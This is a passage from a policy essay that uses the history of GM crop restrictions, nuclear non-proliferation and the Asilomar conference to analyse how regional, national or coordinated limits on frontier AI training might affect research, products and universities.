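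No group of AI customers has the power that supermarkets had over GM crops. Harrison argues that boycotts would not stop AI development because developers are not training models mainly for short-term profit, people use AI in too many different ways to organise a boycott, and many models are free. OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022 and carried on. But a company that spends more than it earns depends on investors, so investors may be the closest equivalent of the supermarkets. A few large investors could end a project quickly if they expected the public or the government to reject it.

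The US Department of Defense is also a powerful buyer, but it objected to a supplier's limits on its product, whereas supermarkets had worried that GM food would upset their customers. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how far the military could use the company's models, including for autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label on 26 March 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

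Employees also have some power to refuse. Google staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. The protest ended one use of AI at Google but did not stop the company's research.

### When developers raise the alarm

The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points to a 1984 article in *AI Magazine* by Edward Dickson, written long before AI or genetic engineering reached the public. Dickson thought the young AI industry could learn from the commercialisation of genetic engineering, and he was already aware that the public might turn against both fields.

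*Genetically Modified Organisms*, the article listed by Stanford University that calls GM crops a "precautionary tale" for AI, draws a closer parallel. It opens with a description that would fit either technology, including a long history as a villain in science fiction. It adds that most scientists and policy elites consider the technology safe, while some commentators warn of catastrophe. That was a fair description of the GM dispute, but in AI, people who build the technology also warn of catastrophe.

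OpenAI's chief scientist has called for common limits on AI, and Jacob Coxon's warning came from inside Anthropic. Monsanto's managers, by contrast, did not publicly warn that their maize could cause a catastrophe. Ordinary AI researchers seem less worried than these insiders, but a politician who wants to restrict AI can still quote the industry's own leaders, whereas European ministers who blocked GM crops had to argue against their own scientific committees.

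Some scholars distrust these warnings. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that AI companies, unlike the targets of earlier moral panics, do much to create the panic themselves. On this account, fear and confusion distract from the harm AI already does and give companies more influence over regulation. If so, alarm could strengthen the largest developers, as expensive approvals favoured the largest seed companies.

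This explanation doesn't fit everyone who gives a warning. A researcher who resigns in protest gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. For companies, the rules they support are a better test. A company using alarm to protect its position would favour paperwork that smaller rivals could not afford, but oppose limits on its own largest training runs.

Experts who warn about a technology also do not decide what happens next. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, looks at early nuclear weapons, 1970s biotechnology, and forensic methods such as lie detectors. In each case, scientists tried to define the public interest but did not control how society assessed or used the technology. AI developers who ask for a careful pause might therefore get badly designed rules, or none at all.

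### Why the place of a restriction matters

The effect of a restriction on research worldwide depends on how much of the work it covers and how much can move:

worldwide loss = share of the work covered × share of that work stopped × (1 − share of the stopped work that moves)

The table applies this to frontier training. All the numbers are invented, and each restriction stops 80% of the training it covers.

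| Where the restriction applies | Frontier training covered | Stopped work that moves | Worldwide loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region with few leading developers | 10% | 75% | 2% |
| The leading country | 70% | 25% | 42% |
| All major countries | 95% | 5% | 72% |

The formula leaves out rivals, who might speed up when a competitor stops or slow down because they have less to copy. It also does not separate academic research from products, which a restriction may affect very differently.

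### Restriction in one region

If the EU alone restricted frontier training, the GM evidence suggests that companies would do the work elsewhere. BASF moved much of its plant science out of Europe, and developers elsewhere added new GM crops while European trials were collapsing. Most leading AI developers are already in the United States, so less work would have to move. The same applies to a single American state. Harrison expected that companies facing strict rules in California could move to Texas.

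Europe's refusal of GM crops affected other countries because traders mix grain from many farms. An AI company can serve some countries and block others, as OpenAI did with Italy in 2023, so one region has less influence over what companies develop for everyone else. A large market would still have some influence, because a company may build a single model that meets the strictest large market's requirements if keeping separate versions is expensive.

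Universities are more exposed to public pressure than companies because they can't relocate. Harrison uses an example from geoengineering to show how little it can take to stop them. In 2021 a Harvard team planned a test flight in northern Sweden for an experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The flight would have released no particles, but Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, demanded that it be cancelled. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and the experiment never took place. Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to such pressure than companies that have already invested heavily.

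European plant science suggests a milder outcome for most academics. Laboratories kept publishing, while some public institutes stopped developing GM crops and others studied their safety. European AI researchers would probably also stay and change subject, perhaps to smaller models or safety tests. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the rules covered university experiments or only very large training runs.

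Products would probably reach the region later and with some features missing, and many people would get around the restriction, as Italians did when they lost access to ChatGPT. Companies would very likely move frontier training elsewhere, because large companies moved their GM crop work and software is easier to supply from abroad than seed. The effect on academic research is harder to predict, since it would depend on public funders as well as the law.

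### Restriction in the leading country

Alarm about GM crops was strongest in Europe, while American developers ran several times as many field trials as European ones. Alarm about AI is stronger in the United States, where the leading developers are. In the survey that Dessewffy describes, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. This makes American restrictions on AI more plausible than the GM history alone would suggest, though rivalry with China makes them less likely.

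Frontier training would almost certainly shrink at first. BASF could transfer staff to other sites, but a company can't quickly move a data centre with its power supply and many thousands of chips. The US government could also block exports of the chips. Harrison thought this control over hardware made a temporary American pause possible without an international treaty.

The longer-term effect is much less certain. Researchers could emigrate, and other countries could build data centres to attract them. Chinese developers might catch up, or they might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. GM crops offer little guidance, because the United States never stopped testing or growing them.

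American stem-cell research, which recovered within a few years of the 2001 limit on federal funding, is a closer comparison. But that policy left charities and state governments free to fund the research. If the law forbade the largest AI training runs, other funding could not make up for it, so frontier research might take longer to recover.

The effect on universities would depend on whether the law exempted small projects. A limit that applied only to the largest training runs would leave most academic work alone, since few universities could afford such runs. Universities might even gain scientists whom companies no longer needed. The EU's GM rules had no such exemption. A university needed consent for even a small plot, and EU approval could cost a non-profit institution more than developing the crop. AI rules that also covered small projects could likewise leave only rich companies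 able to comply.

If the law restricted training, existing products could stay on sale, and companies would have reason to improve them in ways the law still allowed. They might make models cheaper to run, build tools for particular professions or put more work into safety. Like the makers of radiation scanners, AI developers have plenty of room to make their products safer. A restriction on products alone would leave training legal but could reduce the income that pays for it, especially if companies could not predict which models officials would hold back.

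Alarm need not halt research, even in the leading country. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reject the idea that safer AI necessarily means slower progress. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their ability to deal with it. If the US government followed this advice, alarm might redirect research without reducing the total amount much.

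We can be confident that a binding American limit would reduce frontier training in the United States. Any estimate of how much training would fall worldwide after the first year or two is close to a guess, because it depends on what other countries do.

### Coordinated restriction

If all the major countries restricted frontier training together, companies would have few places to go, and the work would shrink rather than move. No such agreement covered GM crops. The EU, whose members shared a set of rules, came closest, but developers could always test their crops in the Americas or Asia.

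Nuclear weapons are a better comparison. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Dozens more have the ability to build them. Governments kept the number low while letting nuclear power spread, which suggests that a treaty could limit the most dangerous AI research and still allow many AI products. But the programme that shared peaceful nuclear technology probably also helped some countries move towards weapons, and widespread AI products might similarly make it easier to train a forbidden model.

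Vermeer thinks international control of this kind could suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier training already needs large resources and many chips, but governments do not yet agree on how serious the risks are. If developers learned to train equally capable models cheaply, inspectors would have much less to look for. Vermeer considers the way governments manage genetic engineering a better precedent for AI that is easy to obtain but still dangerous.

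Scientists have also restrained genetic engineering research themselves. In the 1970s biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar. Restraint was more likely when the risks were obvious, the field was small, respected scientists supported it, governments seemed ready to intervene, and gatekeepers such as journals helped.

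AI meets some of these conditions. Prominent scientists have warned about it, governments have begun to intervene, and only a few companies train frontier models. But journals have little power over companies that can keep their methods secret, and these companies have much more money at stake than university biologists did in 1975.

The research that biologists restrained at Asilomar later expanded. Quartz reports that a biotechnology industry emerged once the guidelines were established, and that scientists have reported no major incidents since. A short, coordinated pause with clear conditions for resuming work might therefore delay AI research without permanently reducing it. By contrast, the European moratorium on GM crops had no agreed end date, and by the time approvals resumed, supermarkets had found other suppliers and some companies had left.

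Under an agreement that governments enforced, frontier training would shrink, but academics could still study smaller models. Some researchers would probably turn to safety and to ways of detecting secret training. Companies could keep selling existing models, although new ones would improve more slowly. These effects are fairly predictable if the agreement holds.

Whether governments would reach an agreement is much harder to say. In early 2026 the EU, the United States and China were still regulating AI in three distinct ways, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, notes that sceptics point to the mixed record of non-proliferation agreements in restraining competition between major powers. A government that suspected a rival of secretly training models would have a strong reason to leave the agreement,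 and inspectors would have to find any hidden data centre before that happened.
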